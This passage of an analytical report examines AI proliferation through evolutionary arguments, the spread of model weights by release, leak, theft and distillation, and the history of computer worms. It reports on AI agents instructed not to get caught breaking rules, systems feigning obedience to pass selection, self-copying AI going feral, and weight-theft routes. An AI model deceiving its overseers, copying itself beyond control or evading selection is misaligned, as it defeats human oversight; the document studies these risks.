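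Geer and colleagues warned computer owners about monoculture, but a population of runaway AI copies would be a monoculture too. If defenders found an input that made one copy reveal its location or stop working, it would probably affect the others the same way. A developer can repair a flaw in a model on its own servers, but escaped copies would keep the flaw unless someone repaired them too. Hospitals and banks that all rely on the same model are also a monoculture, which attackers can exploit.

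An exact copy is also easy to recognise, in principle. A program that scans a disk can identify a known weight file by its hash, much as antivirus software identifies known viruses by characteristic pieces of code. But changing the least significant bit of one weight produces an entirely different hash and practically the same model. Defenders can instead compare the weights themselves, since a file that matches a known model in nearly all of its billions of weights is clearly derived from it. They would still need access to the disk, though, and nobody routinely scans private computers for AI models.

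### How variation returns

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich classify most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection, because some leave more copies than others but the copies don't vary. They also ask whether variation in AI systems would come from copying errors or deliberate changes. With error correction and hash checks, copying errors can contribute almost no variation. When the biologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, a simulated world of competing programs, in the early 1990s, he had to build in random errors because the computer didn't produce them on its own.

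Deliberate changes are common, however. A person can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on new data, and anyone who copies the new file gets the changes. People also merge models by combining their weights. Someone can also change the system without changing the weights, by rewriting the harness or the prompt (the text that the harness feeds to the model at the start of a run). A system can also leave notes for its copies to read, a route that Anthropic studied in 2026. The next copy inherits changes outside the weights only if the prompt, harness and notes are copied too.

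The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues built in 2025, improves coding agents without changing the weights of the language models they run on. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite the agent's code, and tests the new version on programming problems. Good versions go into the archive and can become parents in turn. Over successive rounds, the best agents went from fixing 20 per cent of the real software bugs in a standard test to fixing 50 per cent. As Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, people chose the tests that decided which agents had offspring, so this was closer to breeding than to evolution in the wild. But it shows that exact copies of a model can be part of a population that varies and improves.

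Such changes can also be better aimed than mutations. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* notes that AI systems could inherit traits their predecessors acquired, and could improve by design instead of by random mutation. An athlete's children don't inherit the results of her training, but an AI system that works out a new method can write it down for its copies.

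A weight file therefore can't adapt through exact copying alone, but the whole system often can. Exact copying may even make adaptation safer for the system. Each new virus genome may carry mutations, most of which harm the virus. An AI system, or a person running one, can test a change on one copy, discard that copy if the change fails, and keep the original intact.

### Hendrycks's natural selection argument

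If AI systems can vary, they may also evolve in directions that nobody wants. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that they probably will. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, relies on three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

- Variation: individuals differ from one another.
- Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
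- Differential fitness: some variants spread more than others.

Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions for natural selection. Different users want different systems, developers build new systems from old ones, and the more useful systems spread further. He also argues that natural selection tends to favour selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at others' expense, whether or not this is intentional. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

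His main example is a market in which some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law and others tell them not to get caught breaking it. The agents under the looser rule have more options, so they earn more on average, and other companies copy them even if no one wants a selfish agent. Companies that refuse to hand over decisions to such agents fall behind those that do, and people gradually stop checking the agents' work.

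Hendrycks supports the three conditions with the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

Here *z* is the amount of the trait a system has, such as its willingness to break rules, and *w* is the number of copies it leaves. A bar marks an average. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies. The expectation, E(wΔz), reflects any differences in the trait between systems and their copies.

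Exact copying makes E(wΔz) zero. If every system is identical, the covariance is also zero and the population never changes. But if there are two kinds of system, exact copying lets the more successful kind take over without its traits changing along the way. Suppose half of all agents follow the looser rule and leave 10 per cent more copies in each round than the rest. After 50 rounds, they make up 99 per cent of the population.

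Hendrycks's argument does not depend on exact copying, because retention requires only that new systems resemble earlier ones. A developer can meet that condition by copying a file, by distilling an old model, or by training a new model from scratch with the old one's data and methods. The argument doesn't depend on self-replication either. He compares AI systems to web browsers, which spread when people download them. Chrome drove out Internet Explorer without copying itself from one computer to another. He does expect AI generations to pass far more quickly than biological ones, perhaps several within minutes, and easy copying contributes to that speed. His argument therefore gives reasons to fear that AI will evolve quickly, but it is weak evidence that replicability makes AI different in kind.

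### Breeding or going feral

Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objects that Hendrycks reaches extreme conclusions without a formal model, although evolutionary biology and economics have many. The Price equation doesn't provide such a model, because it holds for any population and so can't show whether selfish systems leave more copies than obedient ones. That depends on who or what decides which systems get copied.

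Boudry and Friederich build their objection on this point. Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions just as life in the wild does, yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by keeping aggressive dogs from reproducing. In terms of the Price equation, the covariance between selfishness and number of offspring was negative. People likewise decide which AI models to develop and release, and they have reasons to reject those that deceive or disobey. Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AI. They also agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "go feral" by copying themselves without human supervision, and those systems vary and compete for resources, natural selection could favour the selfish ones.

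An AI system that understood how people were selecting it could pretend to be obedient. Boudry and Friederich reply that only a system that is already selfish would do this, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. That is a reasonable answer to Hendrycks's account of evolution, but it is less reassuring about the risk itself, because a harmful trait that arose by accident in training could survive if the tests failed to detect it.

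In the 2026 paper *Evolvable AI*, the virus researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They doubt that breeding will keep AI under control, because developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might make the systems harder to control. Farmers selected cows for milk and sheep for wool, which didn't affect their ability to control the animals.

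Boudry answers that people have selected chess computers for ability for decades without making them harder to control. But his own paper with Friederich helps show a weakness in this comparison. They write that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it interacts with the world, and they expect developers to have strong incentives to build AI systems that have one. A system that understands its situation has a way to resist control that a chess program lacks.

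Müller and his co-authors argue that when thousands of people can copy and alter an open-weight model, the result looks more like an ecology than like farming. Boudry replies that thousands of people with their own preferences also bred medieval crops and dogs, and that this produced many types instead of one dominant selfish type. He seems right that decentralised selection is still selection by people. But his reply does little to ease the worry about proliferation, since some people who alter models may want one that attacks computers, and everyone else can then copy it exactly.

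The two sides disagree least about feral systems. Boudry thinks someone will probably release one eventually, by accident or on purpose, and that attempts to eradicate it would favour variants that evade them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe, with obedient AI systems helping to hunt down the feral ones. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, say that waiting for clearer evidence is too risky when the worst outcome might be societal collapse. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments. They acknowledge that this was not a result of evolution, but think it could make an ecosystem scenario possible.

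Neither side offers a way to tell when a system has crossed from breeding to ecology. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a measurable test for this that covers the whole system around a model as well as the model's abilities. Under such a test, a weight file on a disk should count as unable to evolve, however many people have copied it. The same file could count as able to evolve if it ran in a harness that rewrote its own instructions, started new copies and passed the changes on to them.

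## How people spread AI models: release, leak, theft and distillation

The basic physics of the atomic bomb has been public since 1945, yet only nine states have nuclear weapons. The main obstacles are nuclear material, industrial facilities and skill, none of which a state can get by copying a document. Secrecy about designs can't explain why so few states have the bomb. If it did, premise 3 would describe only a difference of degree, because weapons laboratories leak secrets just as AI companies do.

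### What slows the spread of nuclear weapons

Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives a partial list of what a state needs, besides the will, to build a nuclear bomb. The list includes plutonium or enriched uranium, processing plants, physicists and chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, institutions that can manage a large construction project, and somewhere to test the result, but no documents.

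The nuclear material is usually the hardest part of a nuclear weapon to get. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and a typical uranium weapon needs about 90 per cent, so a state has to run thousands of centrifuges for months or years. Plutonium requires a reactor and a plant that can handle highly radioactive fuel. Such plants are hard to hide, and they need parts that other governments can refuse to export.

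The physicists who built the first bombs underestimated the skill involved. In an article for The Independent, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi recount that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems. According to Physics Today, MacKenzie and Spinardi define explicit knowledge as whatever people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy. Bomb-making also took tacit knowledge, as germ weapons did.

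MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) conclude in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, since anyone who wanted them later would have to rediscover much of the craft. An AI model can't be lost this way while its weights survive. If everyone at Meta forgot how to train a language model, the files the company released years ago would still run.

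Their argument applies more strongly to building bombs than to designing them. In the 1960s, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. In about three years they had a design that experts judged workable, but they never had to produce the plutonium or machine it.

Spies and smugglers have also copied designs. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945. Soviet scientists built something close to a copy but could not test it until August 1949, largely because they first needed a reactor to make the plutonium. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and gave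 Libya drawings of a warhead. Libya was still far from having a bomb when it abandoned its programme in 2003. Investigators then found files describing a more compact warhead on computers belonging to Swiss members of the network. The Swiss government destroyed the files it held, but nobody could be sure that no other copies existed.

So premise 3 is already true of bomb designs, but a copied bomb design is less useful than a copied weight file. Libya had the drawings but lacked the factory needed to use them, whereas a weight file needs only a harness and computers to run on.

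### Open release

A developer that publishes a model's weights deliberately gives up control of them. According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and Amazon published those of Ergo on 1 December.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run and alter the model, but can't necessarily rebuild it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included all the information about training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI. In the Libyan case, by contrast, the buyer had the recipe but not the product, which matters more for proliferation.

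Downloading a released model takes little time or money. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion weights. At 8 bits each, they fill about a terabyte, which takes 22 hours to download at 100 megabits a second. A developer can attach a licence that forbids some uses, as Google does with some of its Gemma models. A licence restrains a company that can be sued, but it is unlikely to deter a criminal who downloads the file anonymously.

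Taking a model's file down doesn't retrieve the copies already made, and by then many of those copies may belong to legitimate businesses. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open-weight models. A recall would need cooperation from users with good reasons to refuse, as well as from those who intend harm.

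### Leaks

Meta announced its first LLaMA models in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a torrent link to the weights on the forum 4chan. People who download a file by torrent also upload pieces of it to others, so the number of sources grew with demand, and there was no central server to shut down.

The four models totaled about 220 gigabytes, which would take about five hours to download at 100 megabits a second. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted the weights or tools for downloading them, but the torrent kept circulating. By the middle of March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had written software that ran the smallest model on a laptop, and researchers at Stanford had trained the same model to follow instructions for less than $600. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to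 download.

The leak is good evidence that a file can't be recalled, but only weak evidence of danger, because the models were much less capable than today's. It also shows that giving weights only to approved users is a weak safeguard. If a developer sends weights to 500 people, and each has a 1 per cent chance of passing them on, there is a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one will. In January 2024, a compressed version of a model from Mistral, a French developer, also appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

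### Theft

A developer that never shares its weights still has to keep them on computers that its staff use. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which identified 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing employees and exploiting software flaws. They ranked attackers in five levels, from amateurs to the best-equipped states pursuing a top priority, and proposed a security level to match each. They judged that no company could yet reach the highest security level, and that doing so would require help from governments. They recommended, among other measures, keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them.

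In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states should prioritize keeping model weights from terrorists and small hostile states. They treat known software flaws as the tractable part of the problem. Insiders are harder to guard against, especially those who leak for ideological reasons, and strict security slows researchers down.

The large size of model weights helps defenders a little. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. At 10 megabits a second, a terabyte takes about nine days to copy out, which gives security staff time to notice. A thief can shorten this by compressing the weights, though that makes the model somewhat worse.

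Two early cases at leading AI companies involved secrets other than model weights. In 2024, US prosecutors charged the Google engineer Linwei Ding with stealing confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. In 2023, an intruder read internal messages at OpenAI but did not reach the systems where it builds its models, according to the New York Times. We can learn little from these cases about how often people steal weights, because a successful thief might leave no sign. An inventory can reveal that plutonium is missing, but it can't reveal that someone has copied a file, because the owner still has the original.

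Theft differs from a leak in one way that counts against premise 3. A state that steals a model has an advantage over its rivals only while they lack the model, so it has good reason to guard its copy. The number of holders may then rise by only one. Although the original developer can't confine the stolen copy, the thief can, unless someone steals it again.

### Distillation

Distillation passes abilities from one model to another without anyone copying the weights. A developer sends questions to a strong model, the "teacher", keeps the useful answers, and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used a smaller OpenAI model to translate them. They then trained a model from the Chinese company Alibaba on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. They warned that relying too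 heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

Reuters found this project while reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use out of one expensive query. According to Reuters, distillation can preserve selected skills in a cheaper model but can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and the student's developer still needs advanced chips. Distillation is therefore not exact copying in the sense of premise 2, and a student trained on another student would probably lose some ability at each step.

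In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models. In their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they say the companies have extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They say the companies evaded regional restrictions through a grey market of intermediaries, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched to another supplier when one blocked them. They also say distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy and saves time and money.

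The advisory gives better support for the claim that distillation happened than for the claim that it was the core. It doesn't estimate how much worse the Chinese models would have been without distillation. The volume of data doesn't settle the question either. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, but a small amount of well-chosen material late in training can change a model a great deal.

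Some of the dates are also wrong. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The accusation could still be true, since DeepSeek may have used these two models later, for newer versions of V3.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charges as groundless. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a spokesperson called distillation a neutral and common technique and said some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026) reports that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had not read the allegations but credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation.

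White House officials had made an earlier version of this charge in July, when they accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, as joking that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Moonshot had a few more days than that, because Anthropic first released Fable 5 on 9 June and withdrew it three days later. Such a short time is still a good reason to doubt that Moonshot built K3 entirely from Fable 5's answers, but it doesn't rule out the more modest charge that Moonshot added such answers near the end of training, which could take days. Outside experts quoted by Shen objected that officials had shown no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

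People still disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three had reason to favour their own account, and settling the question would require training comparable models with and without the American models' answers.

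Distillation is as hard to undo as a leak, because closing an account does not remove what the student model has already learned. But a developer can prevent it to some extent. The agencies recommend watching for suspicious patterns of use, sharing intelligence with other companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A developer could also refuse to sell its strongest model, but Horowitz and Kahn observe that companies need to make their models widely available to profit from them.

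These routes can also combine. If a company distils a closed model and then publishes the student's weights, anyone can download and keep an exact copy of the student, which has some of the closed model's abilities. The closed model's developer then loses control of those abilities, even though its own model's weights never got out.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models usually match a closed model's abilities within months. Raschka measures this lag from the day a public closed model first matched an open-weight model's score to the day the open-weight model's weights were released. The lag was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek's R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

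In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI found, using an index that combines results from many tests, that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That gap in ability is similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had measured a lag of three months in October 2025. Mozilla estimated the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete. It found that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can (2 to the power 4.4/5.5).

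Some abilities spread more slowly. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model for computer security, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matches the scores closed models reached at least six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports about the same lag on a visual test that uses photographs of furniture assembly.

| Source and date | What it measures | Lag of the best open-weight model |
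|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning | 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Computer security | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |

The figure for computer security is probably the most relevant to proliferation, since it concerns an ability that people can misuse directly. All these lags are measured against publicly available models. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the best existing model may be longer.

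### Would the abilities spread anyway?

One objection is that premise 3 hardly matters, because capability spreads mainly when other developers work out how to build it themselves, and copying only shortens the delay. Nuclear history partly supports this. Even with Fuchs's help, the Soviet Union had to build its own reactors and produce its own plutonium, and no one gave France a finished bomb. Horowitz and Kahn make a similar point about AI, arguing that export controls give the country imposing them time before others catch up but don't stop the spread.

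Epoch AI's data show how quickly a later developer can catch up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scores 142.0 on Epoch's index, and Epoch estimates that its training took 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations. The version of DeepSeek-R1 released that May scores 142.2 and took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly an eighth as many. A thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could complete that training in about four months.

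The US agencies list Claude 3.7 among the models that DeepSeek distilled, so DeepSeek may have copied what Anthropic knew rather than rediscovered it more cheaply. Nobody can tell which from the lag alone without knowing how much the distillation contributed.

The objection also treats the delay as if it were the same for everyone. Suppose a model costs *C* to create, the cost of re-creating it halves every *h* months, and a group has a budget of *B*. The group can afford to re-create the model after

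t = h × log₂(C/B) months.

If the model cost $100 million and the cost halves every eight months, a company with $50 million can afford it after eight months, and a group with $10,000 can afford it after nearly nine years. If the cost halves every four months, the waits are four months and about four and a half years. These figures are illustrative and leave out skilled staff, whom the small group probably also lacks.

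The "only faster" objection is fairly convincing about rich companies and states, for whom copying may save only months. It is much less convincing about small groups, which get the model as soon as any one of those companies publishes its weights. Small groups would eventually have reached the same capability without copying, but four months is too short for the software repairs and vaccine factory construction that nine years would allow.

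### Whether a released file goes out of date

A released file can't be recalled, but it falls behind newer models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed models on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. This lag grows by a day every day by definition, because the file doesn't change. But competing models had also moved ahead in that time. On 3 December, Kimi scored 337 on the index Raschka uses, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

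How much less dangerous an old model becomes as newer ones appear depends on the harm. In computer security, if defenders use a better model to find and repair the flaws that an old one can exploit, the old one becomes less useful to attackers, except against the many computers that nobody updates. In biology, a model that could coach a novice through making a pathogen would be about as useful ten years later, because human biology would have barely changed. Better vaccines and screening might help, but a newer AI model would not make the old advice stop working.

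Nuclear weapons hardly go out of date in this sense, since even a crude one changes a state's position, as Horowitz and Kahn argue. AI models fall between nuclear weapons and office software, and one that can help someone cause mass casualties is closer to nuclear weapons.

People who have a released model can fine-tune it, improve its harness, or replace it with a newer one. As long as some developers keep publishing weights, anyone who switches to the best open model will be a few months behind the closed ones. If every developer stopped publishing, that lag would begin to grow, but anyone with adequate hardware and a copy of the best models already released could keep using them indefinitely.

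## What computer worms have shown about software that spreads by itself

Release, leaks, theft and distillation all need a person to act, but Premise 4 is that AI systems can spread without anyone doing so. Worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, have spread this way since the 1980s. A worm usually gets in by using code called an exploit to take advantage of a flaw in software the target is running, so nobody has to open a file or click a link.

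### The mathematics of an outbreak

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, describe a worm that attacks addresses at random. Let *i* be the share of vulnerable computers that are infected. Let *b* be the number of computers that one infected computer can find and infect per hour at the start, when hardly any others have the worm. Then

di/dt = b i (1 − i).

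The left side is how fast the infected share, *i*, grows. It is proportional to *i* because every infected computer attacks others. The factor 1 − *i* is the share of vulnerable computers not yet infected. Once half are infected, half of the worm's successful hits land on computers that already have it.

Early in an outbreak, 1 − i is close to 1, so growth is exponential and the number of infected computers doubles every ln 2/b hours, or about 0.69/b. Later, the worm runs out of targets and the number of infected computers levels off.

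Staniford and his co-authors fitted this equation to Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001, and found that *b* was about 1.8 per hour, which gives a doubling time of 23 minutes. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) puts Code Red's doubling time at about 37 minutes. At these rates, one infected computer becomes more than a thousand in about four to six hours.

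Software that copies itself spreads exponentially only if the copies also find new hosts, as the Code Red worm showed. In its first version, a bug made every copy start its random number generator from the same value, so all the copies attacked the same addresses in the same order. New copies mostly repeated attacks that older ones had already made, and the number of infected computers grew only linearly, as a factory's total output does. A week later, a second version appeared with the bug fixed and little else changed. It infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours, according to *Code-Red* by Moore, Shannon and claffy.

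The equation so far assumes that infected computers stay infected. If people clean them up at a rate *g*, it becomes

di/dt = b i (1 − i) − g i.

If people remove a worm from a fraction *g* of infected computers each hour, a computer stays infected for 1/*g* hours on average. If it infects *b* others per hour, the reproduction number R, which is the average number of computers that each infected computer infects, is *b*/*g*. R is below 1 if people remove the worm faster than it spreads.

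This version assumes that a worm can reinfect a computer after someone cleans it, as Code Red could. Restarting a computer removed the worm but left the flaw, and many computers were infected again while their owners were installing the patch to fix it. Unlike a restart, a patch removes the computer from the vulnerable population, which lowers *b* for a worm that searches at random.

Partial patching gives limited protection, however. If each computer stayed infected for a day, Code Red's R in July was 1.8 × 24, or about 43, and owners would have had to patch about 98 per cent of vulnerable computers to bring it below 1. They patched far fewer. Moore, Shannon and claffy tested a sample of the infected computers every day and found that the number with the patch rose by only about 1.5 per cent a day in late July, although the news had widely reported that the worm would return on 1 August.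 When Code Red returned, *b* was down to 0.7, but the worm still infected about 275,000 computers in a day. The patched share rose from 32 to 64 per cent only after that.

### Outbreaks and the speed of response

Six worms show the range of speeds and endings.

| Worm and start date | Computers infected | Speed | Patch available before the outbreak | What slowed or ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
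| Morris, 2 November 1988 | About 6,000, a rough guess | Hours | No | Programmers analysed it and shared fixes |
| Code Red (second version), 19 July 2001 | 359,000 | Under 14 hours | Yes, 23 days | A built-in stopping date, then patches |
| Slammer, 25 January 2003 | At least 75,000 | 90% of targets within 10 minutes | Yes, six months | Too few targets and congested networks |
| Conficker, November 2008 | Over 5 million | Peak after about two years | Yes, weeks | Too few targets, then slow clean-up |
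| WannaCry, 12 May 2017 | Over 200,000 | Hours | Yes, two months | A kill switch |
| NotPetya, 27 June 2017 | No reliable total | Hours | Yes, three months | It ran out of connected networks |

Slammer, also called Sapphire, was the fastest. It attacked Microsoft database software and fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes, which an infected computer could send without waiting for a reply. At first, each copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second. With 75,000 vulnerable computers among the 4.3 billion possible addresses, a copy would hit one about every 14 seconds, so the number of copies would double about every 10 seconds. Moore and colleagues measured a doubling time of 8.5 seconds.

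Many sites began to block the Slammer worm's traffic within an hour. Conditions were ideal for blocking, because the worm used a port (a numbered channel for network traffic) that carried little else of importance. The filters relieved the congestion but did not limit the number of infected computers, because the worm had already reached nearly all the vulnerable ones. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic.

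The faster software replicates, the less time defenders have to respond. One copy becomes about two million after 21 doublings, which would take three minutes at Slammer's early rate and about two months for a replicator that doubled every three days. To keep R below 1, defenders would have to remove each copy of Slammer within about 12 seconds of its arrival, on average, but would have a little over four days for each copy of the slower replicator. People can find a flaw, write a patch and shut down servers in two months, though the Code Red survey suggests that many would not act until the damage was visible.

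A worm could spread even faster than Slammer. *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004) describes a simulated worm that starts with a list of all one million vulnerable computers and reaches 95 per cent of them in 510 milliseconds. Only very small programs can spread this fast. The 13.5-gigabyte model described earlier is about 33 million times the size of Slammer's packet and would take 18 minutes to send at 100 megabits a second.

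### Worms that did more than their makers intended

In 1982 John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory wrote worms to do useful jobs such as posting announcements on idle computers. According to Moore, Shannon and claffy, researchers gave up on worms as tools once they saw how serious a malfunction could be.

A worm released by Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, had such a malfunction six years later. The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy, but one time in seven it copied itself anyway, in case administrators had set their computers to report a copy falsely. Copies piled up until the computers could do nothing but run them. About six and a half hours after the release, Andy Sudduth, a friend of Morris's at Harvard, posted a warning with advice on stopping the worm, but the worm had clogged the network so badly that the warning reached most people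 too late.

Later worms also caused harm through side effects. Code Red's attack crashed some printers and routers that the worm could not infect. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

These accidents support part of Joy's case, since the makers' good or limited intentions did not restrict what their programs did. None of the accidents required a program with aims of its own. Morris's worm followed its instructions exactly, but he had misjudged what they would do on thousands of computers at once.

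### How a secret exploit reached two worms

The exploit behind WannaCry and NotPetya came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which called it EternalBlue. It gave the agency access to computers running many versions of Windows. According to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, the NSA used it for more than five years. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft, but the agency kept it secret because the exploit produced so much intelligence.

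Someone then stole EternalBlue. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish NSA tools. The agency eventually warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* dates the group's release of EternalBlue to that April. Because the group published a working exploit, a buyer of ordinary criminal software needed far less skill to use it than someone who had only read a description of the flaw.

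EternalBlue could break into a computer, but the NSA had not built it to spread by itself. The makers of WannaCry, whom the American and British governments identified as North Korean, added ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, and code to make it spread. On 12 May WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). In England it locked 34 of the 236 National Health Service trusts out of devices and disrupted another 46, several of which had shut down their own systems as a precaution. The health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere.

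NotPetya followed six weeks later, and the same two governments blamed it on Russian military intelligence. The attackers planted it in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian companies used. It looked like ransomware but destroyed data. It spread from Ukraine through the internal networks of multinational companies and also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. It caused more than $10 billion in damage, according to *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026).

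Fortune (2017) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The comparison understates the danger in one respect, since a stolen missile can be fired only once, whereas everyone who downloaded EternalBlue could use it repeatedly. But it also overstates the danger, because Microsoft could protect any computer against EternalBlue with a free patch, and no city has that protection against missiles.

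The Council on Foreign Relations treats this reuse of stolen tools as a type of weapon proliferation. The case involved both routes in the argument, since people spread the exploit and the worms then spread themselves. If people hadn't spread the exploit, WannaCry's makers might never have found the flaw.

### What kept the damage within bounds

The simplest limit on a worm's spread was the number of vulnerable computers. Slammer had only about 75,000 to infect, so it could never have reached two million however fast it doubled. Under the logistic equation, it should have infected 90 per cent of its targets in under three minutes, but it slowed down because its copies were competing for the same network connections.

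Patches reduced the number of vulnerable machines, but not enough to stop the worms. All five of the later worms in the table exploited flaws that Microsoft had already patched. Every health service organisation that WannaCry infected had unpatched or unsupported Windows systems, and most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which a patch was available. The National Audit Office notes that managing their internet-facing firewalls would have protected even the unpatched organisations.

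NotPetya is a partial exception to the rule that patches stop worms. It collected passwords from the computers it infected and used them to log in to others on the same network, so it could take over even fully updated computers. But its makers had chosen these methods in advance, and companies could block them by separating their networks or restricting administrators' passwords.

Some of the limits came from the worms' own makers. Code Red's author programmed it to stop spreading on the 20th of each month and attack the White House website instead. WannaCry checked whether a certain web address existed and stopped locking files if it got an answer. A security researcher registered the address on the first evening, and the attack largely ended. These limits are hard to count as successes for defence. Moore and colleagues judged that Slammer would probably have done far more harm if it had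 carried a destructive payload or targeted more widely used software.

Conficker is better evidence of what defenders can and can't do when a worm's makers fight back. It appeared in November 2008, soon after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. In December its makers updated it to spread through USB sticks and weak passwords too. Each infected computer looked for instructions at 250 new web addresses a day, so Microsoft and others formed a working group to register or block the addresses before the makers could use them. After the group made two mistakes in March 2009, the makers reached some of the copies and raised the number of addresses to 50,000 a day. They then sold fake antivirus software to nearly a million people before losing control of the network.

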